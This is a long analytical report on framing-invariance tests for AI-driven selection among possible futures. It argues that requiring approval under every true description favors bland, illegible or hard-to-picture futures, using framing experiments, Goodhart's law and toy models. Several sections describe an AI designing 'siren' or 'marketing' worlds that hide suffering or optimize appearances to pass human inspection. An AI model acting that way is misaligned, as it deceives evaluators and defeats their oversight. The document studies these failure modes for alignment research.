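# When a Search for Futures People Approve Under Every Framing Favors Futures That Are Hard to Describe

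## Judging a future from a description

A framing-invariance test is a proposed safeguard for choosing between possible futures. An evaluator, who may be a person or a panel, judges the same future many times, each time from a different true description, called a framing. Framings differ in the features they include, their wording and their order. The future passes only if the evaluator approves it under every framing. The safeguard matters most when a computer system does the choosing, because such a system can generate a very large number of candidate futures and keep the ones that do best on the test.

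An evaluator may approve of a future under every framing because it is good, but also because it is bland, too intricate to grasp, or hard to picture, so readers find nothing to object to. The parts of this argument come from the psychology of decisions and from debates about how to give goals to AI systems. No single author appears to have published the whole argument, and joining the parts takes some inference.

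### Which features to describe

In one proposal for steering a powerful AI, the AI lists the futures it could bring about. For every person and every future, it simulates convincing that person that the future will happen, and checks whether the simulated person would try to help the AI or stop it. It adds one point to the future's score for help and subtracts one for resistance, then brings about the future with the highest total. A hellish future should score badly, because the AI tries to convince people only that it will happen, not that it is good.

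A reader of the proposal pointed out that nobody can hold a whole future in their head, so the AI would have to describe some features and leave out the rest. The reader asked which features it would describe, and how anyone could keep that selection from deciding the outcome. The reader also noted that people readily approve futures that sound wonderful but would be dreadful to live in. A population of devout Christians might approve an eternity of rest and worship after reading an accurate description of it, then be bored within minutes of living it.

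Someone describing a future has many ways to choose which facts to include. Suppose that forty facts bear on whether the future is good, and that a description short enough to use can include only five. There are 658,008 ways to pick the five, and about 79 million if their order counts too. It would be surprising if none of these descriptions made a bad future sound acceptable.

An evaluator can also respond differently to "this is going to happen" than to "do you want this to happen?", even when both describe the same future. Someone who believes that bombs will land in five minutes is unlikely to spend those minutes organizing resistance, so under a rule that counts only attempts to stop the AI, that person would not count as objecting.

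### How far wording can move a verdict

The standard demonstration of framing effects is a disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. An outbreak threatens to kill 600 people, and the students choose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 students read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the first program, whose outcome was certain. Another 155 students read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first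 program.

The outcomes are the same under both descriptions. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Each further death also adds a little less to the sense of loss, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. They compare this to judging which of two mountains is taller, a judgment that should not reverse when the viewer moves.

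Different students read the two versions, so the experiment did not show any one person changing their choice. But if the two groups were alike, at most 22 percent of people would choose the certain program under both wordings and at most 28 percent would choose the gamble under both, so at least half would change their choice with the wording.

Later studies have mostly found the same effect, but smaller. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that when 36 research teams repeated the experiment, the effect was roughly 53 to 67 percent as large as the original. His own version, which 1,000 Americans answered during the COVID-19 pandemic, produced a gap of only about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from the same year did find the effect. Gaines had also changed the wording in a way that made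 it easier to see that the options were arithmetically equal, which may partly explain his result.

A third group in his study read a version that gave both the deaths and the lives saved. They chose the certain option slightly more often than the people who read only about lives saved, so their answers did not fall between those of the other two groups. The evidence for that difference is weak, but it is a reason to doubt that putting both framings into one description yields the average of the two verdicts.

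Direct experience may weaken some framing effects, but people cannot experience a future before choosing it. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) discusses labels such as "80 percent lean" and "20 percent fat" for the same ground beef, and cites research in which this sort of effect shrank or disappeared once people could try the product.

### New words and new facts

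Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two kinds of framing that are often conflated. Equivalency framing states the same facts in different words, such as "95 percent employment" or "5 percent unemployment". Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations, all of which may be true. For example, people tend to support government spending on the poor when they hear that it gives poor people a chance to get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes.

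Rewording a question can change people's answers substantially, even when it gives them no new information. Druckman notes that in the mid-1970s, 44 to 48 percent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22 percent would "forbid" it. Other framings do add information, and a person who turns against a policy after hearing what it costs may be responding sensibly. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) go further and treat framing as an unavoidable part of human communication, and its effects as a sensible response to messages that carry different information. Druckman also concludes that citizens mostly handle frames competently, with some isolated failures.

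A safeguard against misleading descriptions has to cover both framings that reword the same facts and framings that change which facts are included. If it covered only rewordings, a describer could leave a famine out of every version and the safeguard would not catch it. But covering both has a drawback. A test that requires the same verdict under every framing can reject a future because an evaluator was swayed by wording or because the evaluator learned a relevant fact, and it does not distinguish between the two.

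Some evidence suggests that the ratings people give to help train AI systems are unstable in the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examine reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training. In a small survey, 15 participants rated two pairs of prompts for harm on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair made the same request in different words, yet ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points between wordings.

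A sample of that size shows very little. Only one of the two pairs produced a statistically significant shift, so the average combines two conflicting results. About 13 percent of participants, or two out of fifteen, moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from roughly 2 to 40 percent. The figures are also hard to reconcile. For the average to reach 17.7 when only two people moved that far, those two must have moved a very long way, or nearly everyone else must have moved by just under 15 points in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the survey as a controlled experiment.

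Their analysis of a larger dataset, PluriHarms, is more useful. It contains 281 cases in which one person rated both prompts of a pair that the researchers judged equivalent. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale in 16.7 percent of these cases, and by 15 or less in 70.8 percent. Framing doesn't explain all of these differences. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2 percent of raters moved by more than 30 points, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3 because people moved in both directions. These raters seem more likely to have had no settled view than to have all been pushed one way by the wording. On a pair about tampering with a nuclear reactor, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording may well have shifted those ratings, though a reader could reasonably doubt that "ignoring alarms" and suppressing an automatic shutdown are the same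 request.

### The steps of the test

If a verdict can depend on the description, an obvious response is to ask for the verdict again under other descriptions. As a procedure:

1. A search puts forward a candidate future, in enough detail for someone to check whether a statement about it is true.
2. Describers write a set of framings. All of them are true. Some reword the same facts, and others select different facts or put them in a different order. At least some of the describers should be trying to make the future look bad.
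3. The evaluator reads each framing and either approves of the future or does not. Where possible, the evaluator judges each framing without remembering the others.
4. The rule accepts the future only if the evaluator approved under every framing. One refusal is enough to reject it.
5. If several futures pass, the search chooses among them, for example by taking the one with the highest score under its least favorable framing.

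Let *s(x, f)* be the evaluator's score for future *x* under framing *f*, and let *t* be the lowest score that counts as approval. The test accepts *x* if its lowest score across all the framings tried is at least *t*. The gap between its highest and lowest scores is one way to measure its framing sensitivity, which is how much a different but truthful description can change the score.

Requiring approval under every framing is meant to rule out futures that people approve only because someone described them in a flattering way. A judgment that stays the same however the future is described probably does not come from the description. Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency across equivalent wordings as one sign of a genuine preference, and Druckman counts it among the basic requirements for a competent one. But Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that, in their own setting, a rater who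 always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can answer consistently while misreading the question.

Suppose a panel applies the test to the disease problem, and a program counts as approved if a majority chooses it. The majority chooses the certain program when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. Neither program is approved under both descriptions, so neither passes. The test has correctly detected that the wording was driving the choice, but the panel still has no program for the epidemic.

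### Search and Goodhart's law

The test is just a demanding form of review when it is applied to one future that somebody happens to propose. This changes when a search supplies the candidates. A search here is any process that generates many candidates and keeps those that do best on a test. Optimization pressure is how strongly the search favors the most extreme scores, and it rises with the number of candidates, other things equal.

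This problem is known as Goodhart's law, which says that once people or machines start aiming at a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what it was supposed to track. Suppose each candidate future has a true value and an error, both drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the evaluator sees only their sum, the score. The highest score among ten candidates is about 2.2 on average, and half of that is error. Among a million candidates, it is about 6.9, and half of that is still error. The larger search finds a better future, with a true value of about 3.4 instead of 1.1, but the overestimate grows by the same amount.

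The problem gets worse when whatever raises the score competes with something the score leaves out. If farms are ranked by acres of wheat, for example, the winner will probably have no orchard. A stricter threshold on the score screens out bad candidates up to a point, but past that point it starts to exclude the best ones, because the highest-scoring candidate is no longer the most valuable one. In other cases, the same thing improves both the score and what it leaves out. The town with the least cholera will probably have little typhoid too, since clean water prevents both. Much therefore depends on whether the qualities that win approval tend to accompany the qualities that make a future good or crowd them out.

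The best-known case of a search finding what passes inspection is a thought experiment about "siren worlds". A malevolent AI can only design future worlds for people to inspect, and any world they approve comes about exactly as designed. The AI designs a world that looks irresistible however long people study it, but hides enormous suffering in details no inspector will ever reach. It can do this because any method of inspection is far simpler than a whole future. If such a world is possible at all, a wide enough search can come across it without anyone, AI or human, intending harm.

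Siren worlds might be rare, since they must contain both misery and the means to conceal it. "Marketing worlds" are the worlds that score highest for seeming good, and they need no hidden evil. Imagine two very capable rulers competing to convince an outside observer that their people are happy. The first governs people who really are happy and leaves them alone, while the second governs puppets and can make them display anything the observer looks for. The second ruler will probably win, even though there may be nobody in that world to be happy.

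The argument doesn't require the computing power to search through whole universes, which nobody has. A system that learned what its inspectors like and designed futures to suit them would optimize the same appearances without an exhaustive search. A stronger objection than the lack of computing power is that nobody has to make the search more powerful than the inspection, and the remedies that accompany the thought experiment work by limiting the search.

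The framing-invariance test instead changes how people inspect a future. A siren world looks good because the inspector's attention stays on its attractive parts, so a single true sentence about the suffering would get it rejected, provided that some describer knows enough to write it. The test may also help against a marketing world, since a dazzling future gives a hostile describer plenty of material. But a search that uses this test will favor futures that people still approve of under the least favorable description, even if no description makes them dazzling. A future can pass by containing very little that any description could make alarming.

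## Bland, illegible and hard-to-picture futures

A future can leave a critic with little to work with by being bland, illegible or hard to picture.

A bland future contains little that would excite or alarm an evaluator under any framing. An example is a town where everyone has a decent flat, a tolerable job and a short commute, and where next year will be much like this one. Even a hostile describer who knows everything about the town can report only that it is dull.

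An illegible future has important features that the evaluator cannot grasp from any description short enough to use. Suppose ten million contracts govern where people may live, work and trade. Each contract is fair on its own, but together they make life worse in a way nobody can understand without tracing how thousands of them interact. Any contract the describer quotes will look harmless.

A hard-to-picture future has important features that people can state and understand but can't tie to a concrete scene, victim or moment. Suppose air pollution shortens the average life by four months. That is easy to understand, but nobody can point to a person the pollution killed or to the day it happened.

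Each property can occur without the others. The dull town is easy to describe and picture. Life under the ten million contracts might be exciting, so an illegible future need not be bland. A hard-to-picture harm can still alarm evaluators. If the pollution took fifteen years off the average life, most of them would probably reject that future, even though they still couldn't be shown a particular victim.

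A future can have more than one of these properties. If the dull town also had the mild pollution, it would be both bland and hard to picture. If the contracts governed the town, it would only look bland, because the evaluator would be alarmed if they understood the contracts. Blandness has to depend on how the evaluator would react to things they understood. Otherwise every illegible future would count as bland, since people are rarely alarmed by what they can't understand. A future with both the contracts and the pollution would be illegible and hard to picture, but no single feature can be both, because people can understand a hard-to-picture feature.

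### Four futures

Four imaginary futures make it easier to see what the framing-invariance test does.

- **Future A** is openly cruel. Nine-tenths of the population live in luxury and keep the rest as slaves, whom they torture for entertainment.
- **Future B** is rich, strange and good. People live for centuries and can share memories with their friends. Nearly everyone is glad to be alive, but thousands die each year on dangerous expeditions.
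- **Future C** is comfortable and static. Everyone is healthy and has enough, and very little ever changes.
- **Future D** is lively and prosperous, but the number of people who pursue questions with no practical use falls by 1 percent a year. Those who lose interest do not miss it.

An evaluator might respond to short, true framings of these futures as follows.

| Future | Framing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
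| A | Nine people in ten live in luxury. | Approves |
| A | The tenth is a slave, and the others torture slaves for fun. | Refuses |
| B | People live for centuries and are glad of it. | Approves |
| B | Friends share memories as easily as meals. | Approves |
| B | Thousands of people die every year on expeditions that nobody needed to make. | Refuses |
| C | Everyone has a home, good health and enough to eat. | Approves |
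| C | One year is much like another. | Approves |
| C | Nobody has made an important discovery in five hundred years. | Approves |
| D | The cities are full of music, sport and good food. | Approves |
| D | Slightly fewer people each year ask questions that have no practical use. | Approves |
| D | Three hundred years from now, hardly anyone will ask them. | Approves |

The test rightly rejects A, but it also rejects B, the best of the four, and accepts C and D. These verdicts are assumptions. Someone who prizes discovery might refuse C after reading its last framing, in which case the test would correctly exclude C. The example only requires an evaluator who can tolerate the worst true sentence about C or D but not the worst one about B.

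None of the four futures is illegible, because a one-line framing could not convey what matters about an illegible future.

Accepting C may not be a disaster. *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (Armstrong, 2019) discusses worlds of very low value. One reader replied that a society like the one in *Brave New World*, where most people are superficially happy, seems to have low positive value rather than negative value, though the route there could involve a lot of suffering if people had to adapt against their will. If C is like this, the main harm in accepting it is that we lose something better, such as B.

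The loss from D depends on how far ahead one looks. The number of people pursuing these questions falls by less than 10 percent over ten years, which hardly anyone would notice, but after three centuries it is only about 5 percent of its original size.

### Honest descriptions and bland accounts

C and D can pass without anyone hiding anything, so giving the describers more access would not help with either. C has nothing worse to find, and in D the evaluator has already read about the loss, understood it and approved. More access would help against a siren world, which has a hidden horror. With the ten million contracts, the describers could have every document and still be unable to explain the problem in a page.

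A bland future is also easy to confuse with a bland account of a future. Leaving the slaves out of a report on Future A would make the report bland without making the future any less cruel, whereas freeing them would change the future itself.

The history of forestry includes both kinds of change. In *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott describes how officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony came to see forests as a source of timber revenue. Their accounts left out the grasses, birds and insects, the leaves that people fed to cattle, and the bark they used for medicine. At this stage only the accounts were bland, and anyone who walked into the forest could still find what they left out.

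In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Scott describes how the foresters then changed the forest to suit the accounts. They planted a single species, Norway spruce or Scotch pine, in straight rows of trees of the same age. For nearly a century these forests gave steady yields at low cost. But they supported far fewer of the plants and animals that build soil, and once they had used up the soil left by the old forest, growth fell steeply. They were also more vulnerable to disease and storms. A second observer would have found the new forest just as bland, because most of the birds and insects really had gone.

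The framing-invariance test offers good protection against bland accounts, because a hostile describer can put back whatever a friendly one leaves out. But since omissions do little to raise a future's lowest score, a search has to raise it by changing the future itself. Better describers may therefore shift the optimization pressure from the reports to the futures they describe.

Scott's essay also describes a real harm that resembles Future D. France once taxed houses by their number of windows and doors, which an assessor could count from outside to estimate a building's size. Peasants then built and renovated their houses with as few openings as possible. Scott reports that the effects on rural health lasted for more than a century. Anyone could have understood the problem, but it would have been hard to identify a particular person who was ill because of a missing window.

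### Legible to whom?

Scott is the source of the term "legible" for a society that an outsider can read. He set out to explain why states so often seem hostile to people who move around, such as nomads and runaway slaves. He came to see efforts to settle them as one of many attempts to arrange a population so that officials could tax it, conscript it and prevent rebellion. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers served similar purposes. Scott compares these simplifications to abridged maps, which show only what interests officials, but notes that a state can also remake much of the territory to match.

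This pressure is the opposite of the one that favors illegible futures. An official has to understand a village to tax it, so the official prefers villages that are easy to understand. An evaluator who can only object to futures doesn't need to understand them, and a feature the evaluator can't understand doesn't lower a future's score. Scott writes in the Cato Unbound essay that local elites used opacity to their advantage, deliberately keeping their communities hard to understand to resist demands from above.

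Both pressures can favor blandness, however. The spruce forest was easy for an official to read, and it also had very little in it.

Whether something is legible depends on who is reading. Scott's example is a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which tells each of them where it goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher who hears the name won't know where to send help. The state calls the road Route 77, which is clear to the dispatcher but doesn't tell anyone where the road leads.

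How hard something is to describe can also depend on the describer and the space allowed, as a recent proof shows. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, that is too much for any human to digest. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a computer checked all 175,187 files and found no errors. The code is thus a complete and correct description that only a computer can use.

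According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published two much shorter versions five days after the announcement. The compact version has about 76,000 lines and the one written to be readable has about 300,000, so the shortest description was not the clearest. Neither is easy for a mathematician to follow. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation in more ordinary mathematical language, but its second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove.

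A future that seems illegible today might therefore become legible with a better describer, a more expert panel or a longer description. But Armstrong argues that people can absorb much less information if their values must not fundamentally change in the process, and a ten-year lecture would probably change the listener. One reader objected that the lecture would mainly change what people want as a means to other ends. The reply was that people often have no settled values on a question until someone asks it, and the wording can then influence the values they form.

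Armstrong also gives a reason to doubt that a terrible future could stay illegible. He accepts that a future might be bad in ways too complex to describe in full. But human values come from humans, so a trustworthy AI should at least be able to name the value that the future violates and explain how it concluded that people hold it. If nobody could even roughly summarize what is wrong with a future, Armstrong finds it hard to see how that future could violate human values.

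This is a good argument when the evaluator can trust the describer. Under the framing-invariance test, some describers are trying to make the future look bad, and any of them could write "this future is bad for reasons you could not follow". The rules allow only true framings, so somebody would have to check that sentence, which may be as hard as judging the whole future. Mathematicians can accept a proof they have not read because Lean checks it against exact rules, but no comparable rules exist for checking whether a future is good.

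In practice, people already approve things whose flaws they don't understand. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem illegible if company leaders and policymakers find it obscure or hard to understand, or if it falls in a common blind spot. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see a serious unsolved problem, but may well release one whose problems are illegible to them. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai doubts that people can make all such problems clear to those who need to understand them, and hopes that future AI advisers might understand them instead.

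Several readers disputed the assumption that leaders act on the problems they understand. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after a widely publicized failure of xAI's chatbot. Making a flaw legible lets the evaluator object, but the evaluator may still approve.

### Avoiding objections and looking attractive

Objection-avoiding pressure favors futures that give the evaluator nothing to object to. A different pressure favors futures that look attractive, and it produces the dazzling marketing worlds. The way a test combines its scores determines which pressure it applies.

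Suppose the evaluator scores Future B at 95, 90 and 15 under its three framings, and Future C at 60, 58 and 56. A search that compares futures by their highest score will choose B, and so will one that uses the average, by about 67 to 58. One that uses the lowest score will choose C. The choice based on the average can easily change, because the average depends on how many framings of each kind the describers write. Two more hostile framings of B, each scoring 15, would lower its average to 46, below C's 58.

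Elections offer a similar choice. In plurality voting, each person votes for one candidate. Suppose 40 percent of voters love an extremist, and the other 60 percent detest him but split evenly between two moderates. The extremist wins. Brams and Fishburn (1988) explain in *Does Approval Voting Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?* how approval voting tends to prevent this by letting people vote for as many candidates as they like. If the 60 percent vote for both moderates, each moderate beats the extremist. The pressure to avoid objections does some good here, as it does when it rules out Future A.

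Approval voting is much more lenient than the framing-invariance test, since a moderate can win even though 40 percent of voters did not approve.

Asking people what they approve of may also give different results from asking what they reject. Brams (1993), in *Approval Voting and the Good Society*, notes that some elections in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union had voters cross off the candidates they did not want. Crossing off some candidates is logically the same as approving the rest, but Brams thinks the two almost surely differ psychologically.

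The closest experimental evidence comes from an imaginary custody case that the psychologist Eldar Shafir published in 1993. One parent was average in most respects. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but also traveled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Some participants decided which parent should get custody, and others decided which should be denied it. The percentages awarding and denying custody to the second parent added up to 119, rather than the 100 expected if the two questions were equivalent. Shafir argued that people give more weight to strengths when choosing and to weaknesses when rejecting, so an option with plenty of both is chosen and rejected more often than an average one.

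Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 people. Two produced effects similar to his, two produced opposite effects and four produced none, and the overall effect was about zero. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replication attempts, also lists a large international project that found a small effect in the opposite direction.

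Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, respond that the meaning of the descriptions had changed. "Average working hours", for example, was neutral when Shafir ran the original study, but people now see it as a good quality in a parent. Shafir and Cheek asked people to rate a new set of qualities and rewrote the case to restore the contrast. Among 552 participants, 71 percent of those awarding custody and 57 percent of those denying it chose the parent with more strengths and weaknesses. In a second version, with 564 participants, the two shares again totaled 119 percent.

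The two researchers registered both studies in advance and used reasonably large samples, so the effect is probably real for these cases. But it seems to depend on carefully balanced descriptions, and one of the researchers had originally proposed the effect. A rival explanation is that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, and so exaggerate the differences between the options when choosing.

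The parent with more strengths and weaknesses resembles Future B, and the average parent resembles Future C. In the 552-person study, a majority vote on whom to choose would have picked the parent with more strengths and weaknesses, but a majority vote on whom to reject would have ruled out that same parent and left the average one. However, the participants were comparing two parents. In the framing-invariance test, an evaluator judges one future at a time and, with nothing to compare it to, might weigh its strengths and weaknesses differently.

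## Why demanding approval under every framing favors them

The argument that a framing-invariance test favors bland, illegible and hard-to-picture futures has four premises:

1. Framing moves the verdict on some futures more than on others.
2. The test rejects a future if even one framing sinks it.
3. The search keeps what passes.
4. High framing sensitivity is not a reliable sign that a future is bad.

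If these premises are all true, the search discards some good futures just because they are sensitive to framing, and a disproportionate share of the futures that remain offer a describer little material. People are most likely to dispute the claim about badness, since the test is meant to reject futures that look bad from some angle. The other premises also have weaknesses, which affect how strong the effect would be.

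### Some verdicts move more than others

Demanding approval under every framing changes how futures rank only if framing affects the verdicts on some futures more than on others. If framing changed every verdict by the same amount, the test would lower all the scores equally and leave their order unchanged.

Shafir and Cheek describe a 1999 experiment that suggests why this might happen. Americans compared a famous person with a less familiar one who had a similar job. When the pair was Ronald Reagan and John Major, 61 percent said Reagan was more confident, and 71 percent said he was more insecure. They knew more about Reagan, so they could more easily think of something that fit either word. A future with many striking features may be like Reagan, because a describer can find support in it for whatever they want to emphasize.

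The custody experiments support the same conclusion, but neither they nor the Reagan experiment tested framing directly. Chandrashekar and colleagues distinguish describing the options differently from asking a different question about them, and these experiments changed the question. The results also vary from case to case. In Shafir's 1993 election problem, 21 percent of participants picked the candidate with more strengths and weaknesses when they had to choose someone, and only 8 percent kept that candidate when they had to reject someone. In the replication, the figures were 9 percent and 29 percent, so the candidate did better when people had to reject someone.

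Sensitivity may also depend more on the evaluator than on the future. People with no settled view can give different answers about almost anything, as the raters who scored the prompts about software seem to have done. A panel with firm, well-informed views might barely change its answers about any future, and the test would then do little to change the ranking.

### One refusal is enough

Economists have used a similar rule to work out what people want when their choices are inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, say that a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if, roughly, the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, regardless of the timing of the choice, the default option or how the information is presented. They warn that if analysts counted every conceivable choice situation, people's choices might conflict too often to give much guidance.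 They therefore let analysts exclude some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the person choosing.

A framing-invariance test could leave out manipulative framings too, but someone would have to decide which true descriptions are manipulative, and that decision could determine whether many futures pass. For example, "Thousands of people die every year on expeditions that nobody needed to make" is a loaded description of Future B, but an evaluator ought to know it.

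The two rules also differ when a person's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the options unranked, and they accept the ambiguity. The framing-invariance test can only accept or reject, so it rejects a future that people approve under some framings but not others, just as it rejects one they disapprove of under every framing.

This strictness has a good defense. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares organizations where two reviewers must both approve a project with those where either can approve it. Suppose each reviewer approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, with independent errors. If both must approve, 64 percent of good projects and 9 percent of bad ones go ahead. If one approval is enough, the figures are 96 percent and 51 percent. If ten approvals are required, about 11 percent of good projects go ahead, but only about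 six in a million bad ones do. Losing nine good futures out of ten is acceptable in a search that can generate millions of candidates, if the survivors are almost all good.

This defense assumes that all good projects are equally easy to approve. Suppose instead that reviewers approve half of the good projects 98 percent of the time and the other half 62 percent of the time. The average is still 80 percent, but about 82 percent of the first group and less than 1 percent of the second survive ten reviews. About 99 percent of the surviving good projects then come from the first group. The strict rule still keeps out bad projects, but it also selects among the good ones by how easy they are to approve rather than how good they are.

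Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, optimize the number of approvals a committee requires. A committee that requires more approvals rejects more good projects, while one that requires fewer accepts more bad ones, and evaluation also has a cost. The best requirement need not be unanimity.

### Counting what could go wrong

A simple model, original to this report, shows why rich futures might be harder to approve. Suppose a future has *k* features that a describer could mention, and each has a 2 percent chance of allowing a true framing that makes the evaluator refuse. If these chances are independent, the future passes under every framing with probability 0.98^*k*. That is 82 percent for 10 features, 36 percent for 50 and 2 percent for 200. If a search generates equal numbers of 10-feature and 200-feature futures, about 98 percent of those that pass will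 have 10 features.

In this model, a simple bad future can even be more likely to pass the test than a rich good one. Suppose a 10-feature future also has one serious flaw, and nine times out of ten the describers find a framing of that flaw that makes people reject the future. The flawed future still passes about 8 percent of the time, more than four times as often as the good future with 200 features.

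The model's weakest assumption is that approvals are independent. Political scientists met the same problem when they modeled government programs as a long series of approvals. Alexander (2008), in *Improbable Implementation*, discusses a model by Pressman and Wildavsky in which the chance of getting every approval is so low that the success of any federal program seems paradoxical. A later researcher dropped the independence assumption, which raised the predicted chance of success.

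The same change matters a lot here. Suppose that every feature carries a 4 percent risk in half of the 200-feature futures and no risk in the other half. The average risk is still 2 percent, but about half of these futures now pass, up from 2 percent. This could happen if some rich futures have a theme that evaluators dislike, such as changing human bodies, and others do not.

A low pass rate also matters less when there are many candidates. Out of a million futures with 200 features, about 17,600 would pass even if the risks were independent. Some of them might be variants of Future B in which people have a safer hobby. So a large search may find rich futures that pass, and its result depends heavily on how it chooses among all the futures that pass.

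### Three versions of the test

There are at least three ways to turn approval under every framing into a rule. The basic test requires every score to reach a threshold. Another version requires the scores to be close together. A third has no threshold and picks the future whose lowest score is highest. The table applies all three to the earlier scores for Futures B and C and to an invented famine, with a threshold of 50 and a maximum spread of 10 points.

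| Rule | Future B (95, 90, 15) | Future C (60, 58, 56) | Famine (8, 6, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score reaches 50 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Scores differ by at most 10 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Highest worst-case score | Second | First | Third |

A small spread is a poor test on its own because it ignores how high the scores are. Nearly everyone who hears about the famine will condemn it, whatever the wording, so its scores are low but close together. A designer could add a minimum score, but the rule would still penalize a future for good news that only some framings mention. It would reject a future with scores of 100, 95 and 80 while accepting one with scores of 55, 53 and 51.

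The threshold version favors bland futures less strongly. Once a future's lowest score reaches 50, making the future blander brings no further advantage, so a search that picks at random among the futures that pass does not keep favoring blander ones. But the test may reject every future. A threshold of 60, for example, would reject all three in the table.

Choosing the future with the highest worst-case score always produces a winner, even when every candidate is terrible. It also keeps rewarding any change that removes the worst remaining complaint. Most of the pressure toward blandness therefore comes from this version, or from using it to break ties among futures that have already passed, an option in the procedure's last step.

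### When nobody objects

Each of these versions needs a rule for evaluators who have no opinion. The procedure set out earlier requires approval, so "I cannot tell" counts as a refusal. But with thousands of framings to check, someone running the search would be tempted to check only for objections and count the absence of any as approval.

That change makes little difference to Future C, which the evaluator understands and mildly likes, but a large difference to the ten million contracts. An evaluator may refuse to approve that arrangement because it is too complicated to judge, but will let it through if they only need to have no objection.

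More framings can help if the flaw is merely difficult to explain. Suppose each framing has an independent 5 percent chance of making the evaluator see the flaw. A future with the flaw then gets through ten framings about 60 percent of the time and a hundred framings less than 1 percent of the time. But if no short framing can convey the flaw, the chance is zero each time, so adding framings doesn't help.

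Requiring approval also excludes good futures that are too complicated to understand. The evaluator must therefore either favor illegible futures or rule them out whether or not they are good. Ruling them out seems safer if the evaluator has an acceptable alternative, such as leaving things as they are.

### A toy model of the lowest score

How much harm the test does depends heavily on whether framing-sensitive futures tend to be better or worse than others. The following toy model, also original to this report, quantifies this.

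Let *V* be a future's true value. Let *s*, on its own, be its framing sensitivity, measured as the standard deviation of its scores across framings. Each framing gives a score of *V* plus *s* times a random draw from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If there are *n* independent framings, the lowest of the *n* draws is −*c* on average, so the expected lowest score is:

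*V* − *c·s*

The value of *c* is 0.56 for 2 framings, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It rises because each added framing is another chance of a very low draw. Adding framings therefore tends to reduce the lowest approval of a sensitive future more than that of an insensitive one, even if both are equally good.

Now suppose that *V* has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates, and that *s* has a standard deviation of 0.6. Let *r* be the correlation between them, which is positive if better futures tend to be more sensitive and negative if worse ones do. The average value of the futures that score highest follows in a few steps:

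1. The deduction *c·s* has a standard deviation of 0.6*c*. Call this *σ*.
2. The variance of the score *V* − *c·s* is 1 + *σ*² − 2*rσ*.
3. The covariance between *V* and the score is 1 − *rσ*.
4. Dividing this covariance by the standard deviation of the score gives the correlation between value and score, because *V* has a standard deviation of 1.
5. The top 1 percent of a bell curve lies 2.67 standard deviations above the average, and the expected value of those futures is 2.67 times that correlation.

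The average true value of the top 1 percent is therefore:

2.67 × (1 − *rσ*) / √(1 + *σ*² − 2*rσ*)

| Framings | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0 | *r* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Selecting directly by true value would get 2.67. If bad futures are the ones sensitive to framing, the test's results stay fairly close to that and are still just above 2 with 1,000 framings. If good futures are the sensitive ones, the test with 1,000 framings does barely better than picking candidates at random.

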